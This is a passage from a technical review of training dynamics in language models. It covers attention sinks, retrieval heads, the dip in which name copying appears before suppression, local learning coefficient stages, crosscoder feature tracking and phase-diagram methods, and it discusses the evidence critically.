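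$$p = 1-\binom{K-2}{4}\bigg/\binom{K-1}{4} = \frac{4}{K-1}$$

If they don't, the model has to guess. Its accuracy is therefore $(1+p)/2$, which is 75% for nine items. When the researchers restricted training so that only this circuit could form, the models' accuracy closely matched the theory. The experiment shows what the second circuit can do alone, but not whether it must form before the third can.

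At each boundary between phases, accuracy rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in 100 steps and the attention patterns changed. In models with several heads per layer, different heads could develop different circuits in parallel. Accuracy then rose more smoothly, but attention measurements still changed abruptly. Heads can also affect one another's development. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes a controlled task in which heads first compete to attend to the most useful position, then specialise one after another.

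The last circuit Minegishi and colleagues describe resembles an induction circuit, since its first layer joins each label to the item before it, as a previous-token head would. The task seems to add stages to the induction transition more than it replaces that transition. But the models are very small and the problem is artificial, and the three distinct stages may depend on the task having only three useful strategies.

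### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are the most common type of specialised head in the larger models that researchers have followed through training. By the end of training, between half and four-fifths of all heads in the three models Xu examined were sinks. A common explanation is that a head must still attend to something when it has nothing useful to copy.

Xu describes the growth of attention sinks as gradual in Pythia 1B and OLMoE, but as a sharp transition in OLMo 1B. The counts for the two ordinary transformers are:

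| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia 1B:** billions of tokens | 1.1 | 6.3 | 21 | 300 |
| Share of heads that are sinks | 0% | 11% | 30% | 58% |
| **OLMo 1B:** billions of tokens | 52 | 117 | 264 | 3,048 |
| Share of heads that are sinks | 0% | 7.4% | 70.3% | 81% |

Between 117 and 264 billion tokens, the number of sinks in OLMo rose from 19 to 180 out of 256 heads. The rise may not have been sudden, because these checkpoints, though adjacent in Xu's sample, are 70,000 training steps apart. The 147 billion tokens between them amount to half of Pythia's entire run. OLMo's growth was still steeper than Pythia's relative to the amount of earlier training. The share of heads that were sinks rose by 63 percentage points in OLMo while the total training text little more than doubled, and by 19 points in Pythia while the text more than tripled.

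Xu's method of counting sinks could also make the change look sharper than it was. A head counts as a sink if it gives the first token at least 30 times the average attention it gives other positions. In a 256-token sequence, just over 10% of its attention is enough. If many heads were near this cutoff, a modest change could push them past it together. Ai2 publishes checkpoints between the two that Xu used, so plotting each head's attention at those steps would help show how fast the change was.

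A change in the training recipe could also have caused the jump. The original 1B OLMo model finished raising its learning rate at step 2,000, long before the jump after step 56,000. If the July 2024 version followed a similar schedule, learning-rate warmup can't explain the jump. The checkpoints alone don't rule out a change in the data or in the length of training sequences.

The difference in the shape of the curves between OLMo and OLMoE could come from the training data, the architecture or both. Xu attributes it to OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design because, he says, both models trained on a corpus called DCLM. But Ai2's model card for this version of OLMo lists a different corpus, Dolma.

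The location of the sinks was more consistent across models. None appeared in the first two layers at any checkpoint, and the earliest lasting ones were in or near the middle of the network. In OLMoE, the third layer had no sinks until about 2.5 trillion tokens, over 100 times as many as the middle layers needed. Xu suggests that the first layers can't support sinks because information from different positions has not yet mixed there.

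*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) tests an intervention, a gate on the output of the attention heads, by training the Pythia 410M architecture with and without it. Without the gate, average attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and later layers. The gate greatly weakened this rise. This fits the explanation that sinks are a way for heads to do nothing, because a gate lets the model reduce a head's output directly. The sharp rise contrasts with the gradual one Xu found in a larger Pythia model, but Xu plotted a count of heads rather than average attention.

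### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads copy needed information from far back in a long text. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) looked for them by hiding a sentence with a random passphrase in a book extract and then asking for the passphrase. A head counts as a retrieval head if, when the model is about to answer, it attends most strongly to the hidden sentence in more than 10% of tests.

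In the finished OLMo 2 7B, 87 of 1,024 heads qualified. Disabling them reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to zero, while disabling 87 random heads had no effect. The model therefore depends on the group, though the test doesn't show that every head in it matters. Some of these heads may also be induction heads, because the question repeats words from the hidden sentence. Bayram treats the two kinds as distinct but doesn't claim that they never overlap.

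Bayram also looked for retrieval heads at 45 checkpoints from OLMo 2's training. A rise in their number would be weak evidence for a transition, because the count depends on the cutoff and the length of the test text. Even for the finished model, the count varied between 81 and 95. A stricter test that measured attention while the model wrote out the passphrase selected a different set of heads, with an overlap of only 47%.

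Researchers also need to compare any rise with the training schedule. Ai2 switched OLMo 2 to a different data mixture for the last part of training, so an increase that continued to the end could be partly due to the new data.

### Copying develops before suppression

In the examples so far, a model gets better at something. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studies a case in which Pythia models temporarily get worse. The models complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible continuation is "Mary", the name that appears once, but early in training the models begin to prefer "John".

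In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy in a choice between the two names fell to 32% at step 2,000 and later recovered to nearly 100%. The ordinary loss kept falling, from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, so the dip was not visible in the training curve. The dip also occurred in all nine additional runs, which varied the seed, the data order or the starting parameters. At the lowest point, both names were unlikely answers, with average probabilities of 2.4% for the repeated name and 1.2% for the correct one.

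Dahiya and Blondin first found where in the sentence the problem arose. They replaced the residual stream in several layers at the second "John", using either the stream from a sentence with a different name there or random numbers of the same overall size. They then measured the logit for the correct name minus the logit for the repeated one:

| Stream at the second "John" | Step 2,000 | End of training |
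|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.75 | +3.79 |
| From a sentence with another name | +0.20 | −0.33 |
| Random | +0.17 | −0.34 |

Information at the second mention pushes the early model toward wrong answers, but the mature model depends on it. Replacing the stream at other positions also had large effects, but none changed direction during training.

Early in training, the cause is a set of heads that copy the repeated name. Replacing their output with an average from sentences without a repeated name improved the preference by 0.18 to 0.80 logits in every model tested. To check that the heads copied names, the researchers changed only the information these heads read from the first "John". The heads' contribution then favoured the substituted name.

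These heads seem to copy a name because it is a plausible answer, whether or not it is the right one. They are not simple induction heads. The sentence ends in "to", and "the" followed the earlier "to", so strict induction would predict "the".

The mature model has another head that lowers the repeated name's logit. In the 160-million-parameter model at step 2,000, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention and had almost no direct effect on that name's logit. Both the attention and the effect increased as the model recovered. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the mature head's parameters into the early model, the preference for the correct name rose by 35–68% of its total gain during training, depending on model size.

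The transplant is strong evidence that the missing suppression is a large part of the problem. However, it changes a single checkpoint, not the course of training, so it doesn't show why suppression develops late. The dip also shows that forecasts based on components can be wrong. A researcher who saw name-copying heads become stronger might expect performance on this task to improve, even though it was about to get worse.

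### Many changes in the same period

Several of these changes happen within a small part of Pythia's training. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, examined three of them together: the appearance of induction heads, the appearance of syntax heads, and the point at which a model's predictions best match human reading. They measured this match by how much the model's word probabilities improve a statistical prediction of how long people take to read each word.

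Earlier researchers had noticed that models' match to human reading data peaks after about 2 billion tokens, and suspected that this amount of text was itself important. Aoyama and Wilcox trained small GPT-2-style models with different batch sizes, which made specialised heads form much earlier, at around 64 million tokens in the main two-layer model. The peak moved with the heads' formation on three of the four collections of reading data. This rules out a fixed amount of text as the cause and suggests that the two events have something in common.

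The events might not be simultaneous, though. Aoyama and Wilcox date each one to the first checkpoint where a score passes a cutoff. Each of their early checkpoints comes after twice as many training tokens as the one before, and Pythia's are about as far apart at this point in training, so two events dated to the same checkpoint could be almost a factor of two apart in training tokens.

Adding dates from Howe, Xu, Yin and Steinhardt, and Dahiya and Blondin gives a rough sequence for Pythia models of various sizes:

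| Event | Billions of training tokens |
|---|---|
| Induction heads appear | 1.1–2.1 |
| Syntax heads appear | About 2 |
| Predictions best match human reading | About 2 |
| Preference for the repeated name is strongest | 2.1–4.2 |
| First attention sinks appear | 1.1–6.3 |
| Function vector heads appear | About 34 |

All but the last of these changes occur within about the first 2% of training. Pythia's learning rate also peaks in this period, about 1% of the way through the run, which might affect several of them at once. But attention sinks aren't part of the same event in every model. In OLMo and OLMoE, half of the heads became sinks only after 10 to 20 times as many tokens as it took for the induction circuit to form.

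Aoyama and Wilcox tested whether the specialised heads cause the later decline in the match with human reading. They disabled one head at a time in five models and compared the effect with how specialised the head was. In one 70-million-parameter model, removing heads with high prefix-matching scores improved the match, with a correlation of 0.7. But across 200 such comparisons, the correlations often had opposite signs in the GPT-2-style and Pythia models, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

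They then trained two-layer models with a penalty on either syntactic attention or induction. The syntactic penalty generally left the finished models closer to human reading, while the induction penalty had mixed results. Neither consistently stopped the decline. Induction heads can't be essential to the decline, because it also began in a one-layer model, which can't form them. A model with no attention layers showed no decline at that point.

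Researchers could use the penalties to test which of the early changes depend on one another. Each penalty suppressed its intended kind of head and reduced the associated ability, either grammar or in-context learning. If a penalty on syntactic attention also delayed induction heads, or the reverse, that would show the two are linked, which shared timing alone can't. If neither penalty delayed the other kind of head, the two would be separate transitions that happen to occur together.

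## Detecting transitions without knowing the circuit

The measurements described so far require researchers to know what they are looking for, so they would miss a circuit that nobody has thought of. Several groups have tried to detect transitions with quantities they can calculate for any network, such as measures of the loss's shape around a checkpoint. A sudden shift in such a quantity can show when something changed inside the model, but researchers still have to find out what changed.

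### What the local learning coefficient measures

A network can usually change some of its parameters without changing its loss. The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) measures how much of this freedom it has. Start from a parameter setting with the lowest loss in its neighbourhood, and consider all the nearby settings whose loss is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of it. As the margin gets smaller, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as

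$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. When it is low, the volume shrinks slowly, and mathematicians call the setting more *degenerate*.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, $w$. If its loss is $w^2$, the settings within the margin lie between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The width of this range is $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the width is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4:

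| Margin $\varepsilon$ | Width for loss $w^2$ | Width for loss $w^4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

Making the margin 100 times smaller makes the range 10 times narrower for $w^2$ but only about 3 times narrower for $w^4$, which has a flatter bottom. If the loss doesn't depend on $w$, the range doesn't shrink and the LLC is zero.

The LLC is different from curvature, though the two are easy to confuse. A loss of $100w^2$ curves more sharply than $w^2$, so the range of $w$ that keeps the loss within a given margin of its minimum is a tenth as wide. But both ranges shrink at the same rate as the margin shrinks, so both losses have an LLC of 1/2.

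When several parameters affect the loss separately, their contributions to the LLC add up. A loss of $w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2$ has an LLC of 3/2, and $w_1^2+w_2^4+w_3^4$ has an LLC of 1. The LLC is at most half the number of parameters, so researchers also interpret it as a measure of complexity, similar to a count of the parameters the model effectively uses. The earlier example, with loss $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$, has three parameters, but once their product is 1, a change in $c$ can compensate for any small change in $a$ and $b$. Only one independent direction raises the loss, so the LLC is 1/2.

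### Estimating it by sampling

Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a network with millions of parameters. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use an estimator that Lau and others developed:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_n(w)\big]-\ell_n(w^*)\Big]$$

Here $w^*$ is the checkpoint, $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples of data, and $\beta$ is a setting that controls how strongly the loss restricts the search. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over parameter settings near the checkpoint, drawn with probability proportional to

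$$\exp\Big(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

In practice, a program starts at the checkpoint and makes many small random changes to the parameters. The first term in the exponent pulls the parameters towards low loss, and the second, with strength $\gamma$, keeps them close to the checkpoint. If the checkpoint is very degenerate, many nearby settings are nearly as good, so the average loss rises little and the estimate is low.

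The formula gives the right answers for the two examples. If the loss is $w^2$ and we ignore $\gamma$, the sampled values of $w$ follow a normal distribution with variance $1/(2n\beta)$. The average loss is therefore $1/(2n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2. The same calculation for $w^4$ gives 1/4.

Training real networks violates some of the estimator's assumptions. The most serious of these is that $w^*$ is a local minimum. A checkpoint from the middle of training generally isn't one, since the loss is still falling, and the random search may find settings with lower loss. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates by making $\gamma$ large enough, but they leave open the question of why this works. They suggest that the estimator may effectively be measuring the LLC of some function other than the loss.

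The theory also assumes that the loss comes from independent samples, but a language model makes many overlapping predictions from each text. Correcting for this made little difference in their test on a different task.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* that the true LLC of a transformer is generally unknown, so they can't check their estimates against it. But they think it is reasonable to trust which of two estimates is higher. Most conclusions from this work therefore depend on whether the LLC rises or falls, or on which of two heads has the higher LLC.

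### Bayesian transitions and training

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which explains when a Bayesian learner's belief jumps from one region of parameter settings to another. For a region around a local minimum $w^*$, the *free energy* after $n$ samples is approximately

$$F_n\approx n\,\ell_n(w^*)+\lambda\ln n$$

The learner assigns most of its probability to the region with the lowest free energy. The first term is smaller for more accurate regions, and the second is smaller for simpler ones. Since $n$ grows much faster than $\ln n$, accuracy matters more as data accumulate.

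Suppose region A has a loss of 3.00 and an LLC of 20, while region B has a loss of 2.99 and an LLC of 40:

| Samples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Favoured region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30,184 | 30,268 | A |
| 19,800 | 59,598 | 59,598 | Neither |
| 30,000 | 90,206 | 90,112 | B |

The odds between the regions depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. Around the crossover, 1,000 extra samples move the learner from 99% belief in A to 99% belief in B. This is a *Bayesian transition*, and it is sudden even though the regions never change and the data arrive steadily.

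A training run, by contrast, follows a single path through the parameter space. It may never reach the region that a Bayesian learner would favour, or it may take a path on which the loss falls smoothly. The theory therefore does not predict when a training run will change, or that it will change suddenly. Hoogland and colleagues use the theory as an analogy. They look for *plateaus*, points where the LLC briefly stops changing, and treat the periods between them as stages of development. They expect changes within these stages to be more gradual in larger models.

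### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues applied this method to a two-layer transformer without MLPs, the kind of model in which Olsson and colleagues had the clearest evidence about induction heads. It has about 3 million parameters and trained for 50,000 steps on text from the Pile, the collection on which Pythia also trained. Plateaus in the LLC divided the run into five stages. The researchers then measured the model's behaviour and attention heads to find out what had changed in each one:

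| Stage | Steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token usually follows another |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common phrases; use of token positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Attention to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads; in-context learning |
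| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No major change found |

The evidence for LM1 comes from comparing the model's predictions with counts of token pairs in the training data. The two were most similar near the end of the stage, when the model was 0.3 nats above the best possible score for this comparison. They then diverged because the model had started to use earlier tokens as well as the current one.

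In LM2 the model became much better at finishing common sequences of three or four tokens. Its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so many ordinary words are split into several tokens, and a sequence can be a single word such as "Linux" or "database". Erasing the information about token positions increased the loss during LM2, though it had made almost no difference during LM1.

The parts of the induction circuit also began to connect in LM2, before any head had the right attention pattern. The parameters of the future induction heads increasingly matched what the future previous-token heads write to the residual stream. This supports the earlier point that a low attention score doesn't mean a head's parameters are still unformed. Attention to the previous token then rose over LM3 and LM4 in two first-layer heads. In LM4 two second-layer heads became induction heads, and the in-context learning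 score improved. (An appendix describes the prefix-matching score as attention to the earlier A itself, when an induction head should attend to the B after it. If this is not a slip in the description, the score measures duplicate-token attention.)

These stages were barely visible in the loss curve. Much of the difference between the loss figures in the table is due to the stages' different lengths. Per doubling of training steps, the loss fell by 0.43 nats in LM2, 0.47 in LM3 and 0.40 in LM4, then by 0.22 in LM5. A researcher with only these averages could not tell that the model had changed from memorising phrases to forming an induction circuit, although averaging over a whole stage could hide a small bump like the one Olsson and colleagues saw.

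These figures also qualify the earlier claim that the language model went through a stage in which complexity fell while the loss stayed roughly constant. The LLC fell slightly in LM3, but the loss fell at least as fast as in the neighbouring stages. The same study has a better example in a transformer with 50,000 parameters, which has to predict the next output from noisy input-output pairs that follow a hidden linear rule. In two consecutive stages its LLC dropped by 12 and then 44, while the loss fell by only 0.07 and 0.05.

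During those two stages the regression model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Many of the weights in its final normalisation step also shrank to zero, which may partly explain why the LLC fell. This case is stronger evidence for the method than the rediscovery of induction heads, because a researcher watching the loss would have had no reason to test the model on unusual inputs at that point. The theory doesn't yet explain such simplification. Lowering the LLC at constant loss would reduce the free energy, but in the standard account of a Bayesian transition the LLC rises.

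All five seeds of the language model went through stages LM1 to LM4. In three of them, LM5 split into further stages, but the estimates are noisy late in training and the researchers drew no conclusions from the split. The regression model's five stages also recurred in all five seeds. The more familiar curvature measures detected only one of the four boundaries between those stages.

The size of the estimates is harder to interpret than their direction. The language model's estimated LLC rose by 58 in total, whereas a model that fully used 3 million parameters would have an LLC of 1.5 million. With the reported settings, $n\beta$ is about 22, so a rise of 58 means that the random changes raised the loss by 2.7 nats more at the end of training than at the start. That is more than the entire reduction in loss during LM1, and far larger than the tiny margin $\varepsilon$ in the definition.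 The estimate clearly responds to changes in the model, but it may be measuring something broader than the LLC.

The researchers' claims have become more cautious. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanied the 2024 preprint, says in-context learning emerges in "discrete, interpretable developmental stages". The published paper calls the stages "approximate" and the results "suggestive evidence" of a link between degeneracy and development.

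### Separate measurements for each head

A single LLC for the whole network can hide changes in its parts, so Wang and colleagues developed *refined* LLCs. They compute a *weight-refined* LLC for one attention head by sampling only that head's parameters and holding all the others fixed. For a *data-refined* LLC, they measure the loss on a different kind of text, such as computer code.

They applied both to the same kind of two-layer model. The heads' weight-refined curves were similar at first and then diverged. Automatically clustering the heads by the shape of these curves alone produced the same groups as classifying them by function: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and *multigram* heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens that may have gaps, such as an opening bracket followed later by a closing one.

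This agreement suggests that heads with different functions also develop differently. But the multigram group is less precisely defined than the others, because the researchers put a head there if it didn't fit any of the other types. They checked the group by ablating its heads, which tended to make multigram prediction worse. In the second layer, heads with a higher LLC had generally memorised more multigrams, while simple algorithms could describe the heads with a lower LLC.

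The model's two induction heads had almost identical LLCs on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. They removed each head in turn and found that the predictions that worsened most without that head involved punctuation and special characters more often than those that worsened most without the other.

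### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues also used the refined LLC to find a circuit that nobody had described before. A single attention head can learn simple multigrams, but more complex ones may require heads in both layers to work together. The researchers suspected that developing this coordination might displace some simple patterns the model had already memorised.

To test this, they used a one-layer transformer to generate text that contained only simple patterns, then measured each head's LLC on that text throughout training. From LM3 onwards, the LLC fell for the multigram heads in the first layer and, for a time, rose for those in the second. The fall surprised the researchers because ablation indicated that these first-layer heads mainly predicted multigrams throughout training. They proposed that the heads were shifting from simple patterns to supporting the second layer,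 and further ablations fitted this explanation. Removing one of these heads at step 8,500 impaired the prediction of one set of multigrams. By the end of training, removing the same head mainly impaired bracket matching, in which a second-layer head specialised.

Wang and colleagues then tested the connection between the layers with *path patching*, which changes what one component receives from another and leaves all other connections intact. They replaced the output of the first-layer multigram heads with its average, but only in the input to the bracket-matching head. On sentences with nested brackets, the loss began to increase at about the time they had predicted. On sentences without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training. The bracket-matching head therefore seems to depend on the first layer mainly for the harder, nested cases.

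This is the clearest case in which an LLC measurement led researchers to a new mechanism, though they already suspected that the layers would coordinate and chose a data set to reveal it. Ablation and path patching provide most of the evidence that the circuit exists. The model is also very small and has no MLPs, and larger models might match brackets in another way.

### One dictionary of features for many checkpoints

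Another approach tracks the concepts a model represents, regardless of which heads or parameters produce them. Many researchers think models represent concepts as directions in the residual stream, called *features*, and fit in more concepts than the stream has dimensions by letting these directions overlap. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each vector in the stream as a combination of a few of them.

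Training a separate autoencoder for every checkpoint produces dictionaries that are hard to match up. A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary for all of them. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, give the same token in the same text to every checkpoint and combine the resulting vectors $a^\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for a checkpoint:

$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W_{\text{enc}}^\theta\,a^\theta(x)+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat a^\theta(x)=W_{\text{dec}}^\theta f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}^\theta$$

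The numbers in $f(x)$ say how active each feature is on this token, and all the checkpoints share them. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, $W_{\text{dec}}^\theta$, which turns these activations back into an approximation of its vector. Training minimises

$$\sum_\theta\big\lVert a^\theta(x)-\hat a^\theta(x)\big\rVert^2+s\sum_\theta\sum_i\Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\theta\rVert\big)$$

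The first part penalises poor approximations. The second, whose strength is $s$, penalises using many features. If a checkpoint doesn't represent a feature's concept, this second penalty pushes the length of the feature's decoder vector at that checkpoint towards zero. Researchers can therefore follow a feature through training by plotting this length. As a check, Ge and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each checkpoint to predict from the model's vectors whether a feature was active. The classifier's errors were smaller where the decoder vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

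They used 32 checkpoints each from Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B, and a middle layer of each model. Some features were present in the untrained model, dropped briefly around step 128, and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000, so the actual onset could be hundreds of steps earlier or later.

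Some features reached full strength abruptly and others gradually. Once formed, most lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. That is a large share, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, and a feature that formed at that step and lasted to the end would be present in only 66% of them.

Ge and colleagues also report that feature directions turned sharply at around step 1,000, so that those before and after were almost perpendicular. They calculated this for features that emerge during training. A feature that barely exists has no well-defined direction, so part of this turn may only be noise in the early directions.

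### Induction features and induction heads

Ge and colleagues used simple rules to identify a few familiar kinds of feature in Pythia 6.9B. Previous-token features, which are active after a particular token, appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which are active on the second A when a text contains A B twice, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

The features appear in the same order as the corresponding attention heads, but at very different training steps. In the Pythia models that Howe examined, prefix matching jumped between steps 512 and 1,000. Ge and colleagues' rule requires a feature to be inactive on the first A B and to fit the pattern at least 20 times in the texts that activate it most. Passing this test therefore takes more than some head attending to the right token, and the feature must also be visible in the one layer the crosscoder covers.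 The dates of induction features can't be used to date the induction circuit, and the gap between the two dates suggests that a dictionary of features may not reveal circuits directly.

More complex features tended to peak later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated 100 features for complexity, from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme found in many contexts). The correlation between complexity and peak time was 0.31, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in peak time.

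*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reduces the computing the method requires by comparing only two or three checkpoints at a time. It compares Pythia after 1 billion and 286 billion tokens and finds that detectors for particular tokens were replaced by more abstract grammatical ones, even after accuracy had stopped improving. Comparing two checkpoints can show what changed but not how quickly. The comparison also works less well when the checkpoints are far apart, because more dictionary entries go unused.

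### Two phases of learning

The loss falls fastest in the first thousand steps, when few new features have formed. To find out what the model was learning during this period, Ge and colleagues compared its predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs in ordinary text. Both differences quickly became small, and the training loss approached the lowest a model could reach using those frequencies alone. They call this period the *statistical learning phase* and the period after it the *feature learning phase*.

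They also measured how much the features overlap. If $W_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ at one checkpoint, and $\hat W_i$ is the same vector scaled to length 1, the feature's *dimensionality* is

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature that overlaps with no other has a dimensionality of 1, while two equal features that point in the same direction have 1/2 each. The features' total dimensionality fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. Ge and colleagues take this to mean that the untrained model's features were compressed to make room for new ones.

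The order of learning agrees with LM1 in the small model, which also learned token pairs first. These results support each other because they come from different methods and models. The absence of features from the early phase is less certain. As Wang and colleagues note, a transformer can predict token pairs using only the parameters that convert tokens to vectors and back. A crosscoder in a middle layer would miss much of that learning. The boundary between the phases may therefore partly reflect a shift from learning at the ends of the network to learning in its middle.

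### From features to performance

To connect features with abilities, Ge and colleagues estimated how much each one contributed to three tasks: making verbs agree with their subjects, continuing repeated patterns, and choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. For verb agreement, they compared a sentence $x$ with a version $\tilde x$ in which singular and plural were swapped:

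$$\text{attr}_i=\big(f_i(x)-f_i(\tilde x)\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

The measure $m$ is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 for "The teachers near the desk" and 0 for "The teacher near the desk", and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to $m$. Its contribution is then 0.6. This estimate is a linear approximation, which the researchers improved by averaging the slope over several points between the two activations.

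In Pythia 160M, features for plural nouns appeared first. Features that mark phrases like "near the desk" appeared later, and three of these were each the largest contributor at different times. This resembles the turnover Xu found in induction heads, where the ability persisted while the components responsible for it changed.

Removing a few dozen of the top features disrupted each task, and keeping only a similar number recovered it. This is good evidence that the model uses these features at each checkpoint. Ge and colleagues describe a causal link between the *evolution* of features and performance, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. They changed activations in saved models but never prevented a feature from forming, so the limits of ablation apply here too.

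### Hidden states and a phase diagram

Researchers can divide training into stages with less computation by summarising each checkpoint with a few numbers and fitting a statistical model to them. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) does this with a *hidden Markov model*. The numbers are metrics calculated from the network's parameters, such as the parameters' overall size. In this model, each checkpoint is in one of several states, each state has its own typical range of metrics, and a run moves between states with certain probabilities. Fitting the model to many runs assigns a state to every checkpoint, so researchers can see whether runs with different seeds pass through the same sequence of states.

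The method assumes separate states, partly because studies of induction heads and grokking had found distinct stages. But a hidden Markov model will also divide a steady trend into states. If a metric rises at a constant rate from 0 to 30, a model with three states might assign 0–10 to one state, 10–20 to another and 20–30 to the last. The states are useful for comparing runs, but they don't show that anything happened suddenly.

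*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses them to compare language models that saw their training data in different orders. The researchers calculated 14 metrics for these models. Two statistical criteria favoured five states, and the researchers used the same five for every order so that they could compare how long each model spent in a state without its definition changing.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, summarise a model by the arrangement of its residual-stream vectors. They ran 96 long documents through each model and calculated two numbers for every document at every layer. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the document's average vector and the average of the other documents, and let $C$ be the covariance of the vectors within the document. Then

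$$u=\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}C^2}},\qquad d_C=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}C)^2}{\operatorname{tr}C^2}$$

The first number is high when it is easy to tell which document a token came from. The second is the participation ratio of the vectors within a document, in its more common form rather than Xu's.

Plotting these two numbers at each layer gives a path for each document. The paths all ended in the same central region in eight trained models, but drifted away from it in most of 156 versions with random parameters. Song and colleagues also examined 19 checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B. The share of deep-layer points inside the central region rose from almost zero to the great majority between training steps 256 and 512.

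A second quantity changed in the same interval. The researchers describe the movement $v_t$ from one layer to the next with the equation

$$v_{t+1}=\alpha v_t+F(x_t)+\eta_t$$

where $F$ depends on the current position $x_t$ and $\eta_t$ is random variation. The coefficient $\alpha$ measures how far a document tends to keep moving in the same direction. It averaged 0.29 in the untrained networks and about zero in the trained ones, and in Pythia it dropped to nearly zero between steps 256 and 512.

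Song and colleagues interpret this as a phase transition, but not all of their evidence shows a jump. The rate at which neighbouring paths converge was about zero early in training and later became positive without an abrupt change. The share of points inside a region also depends on where its border lies, so it could rise steeply if many points moved steadily across the border. The untrained Pythia model already had its deep layers in the central region. The researchers classify it as untrained because of its $\alpha$, so position alone does not identify the phase.

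The jump ends at 1.07 billion training tokens, just when prefix matching starts to jump in the Pythia models that Howe studied. Song and colleagues did not measure induction heads and mention them only as another example of an abrupt change. Previous-token heads were already fairly strong by step 512, so they are one possible cause, but much else changes this early in training and the learning rate is still rising.

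### Cost and sensitivity to settings

These tools differ greatly in how much computation they need. Estimating the LLC at every checkpoint of the 3-million-parameter language model took about 200 hours on one GPU. Hoogland and colleagues found that the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same procedure would take over 60,000 hours for a billion-parameter model. They later cut the 200 hours to about two per run by sampling less, though on a different kind of chip. Refined LLCs need separate sampling for each head and each kind of data.

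The compute needed to train a crosscoder grows with the number of checkpoints, because each one has its own encoder and decoder. Ge and colleagues' largest dictionary has 98,304 features for 32 checkpoints and vectors of 768 numbers, which comes to about 4.8 billion parameters. That is 30 times as many as the model it describes, for a single layer. This discourages researchers from using more checkpoints, which they would need to measure how sudden a change is. Hidden Markov models and phase diagrams take much less compute, since they need only the language model's parameters or a single pass through some documents.

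The methods that need the most compute also have the most settings to adjust. In LLC estimation, the estimate can become unstable if the random steps are too large, and it doesn't settle if they are too small. If $\gamma$ is too weak, the search moves away to a better solution. Settings that work at the end of training can fail at earlier checkpoints, so researchers need to test them at both stages. For crosscoders, the size of the dictionary affects what they find. The 6.9-billion-parameter model had a smaller dictionary than the 160-million-parameter one, and its features filled a smaller share of the available dimensions.

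### Choosing boundaries and explaining them afterwards

Hoogland and colleagues find stage boundaries automatically, but only after choosing the spacing of the checkpoints, how much to smooth the LLC curve, whether to measure its slope against steps or their logarithm, and how flat the curve must be to count as a plateau. The boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500 depend less on these choices because the LLC changes direction there. At 900 and 17,000, the LLC rises on both sides and only slows at the boundary, so a stricter definition of a plateau could merge LM1 with LM2, or LM4 with LM5.

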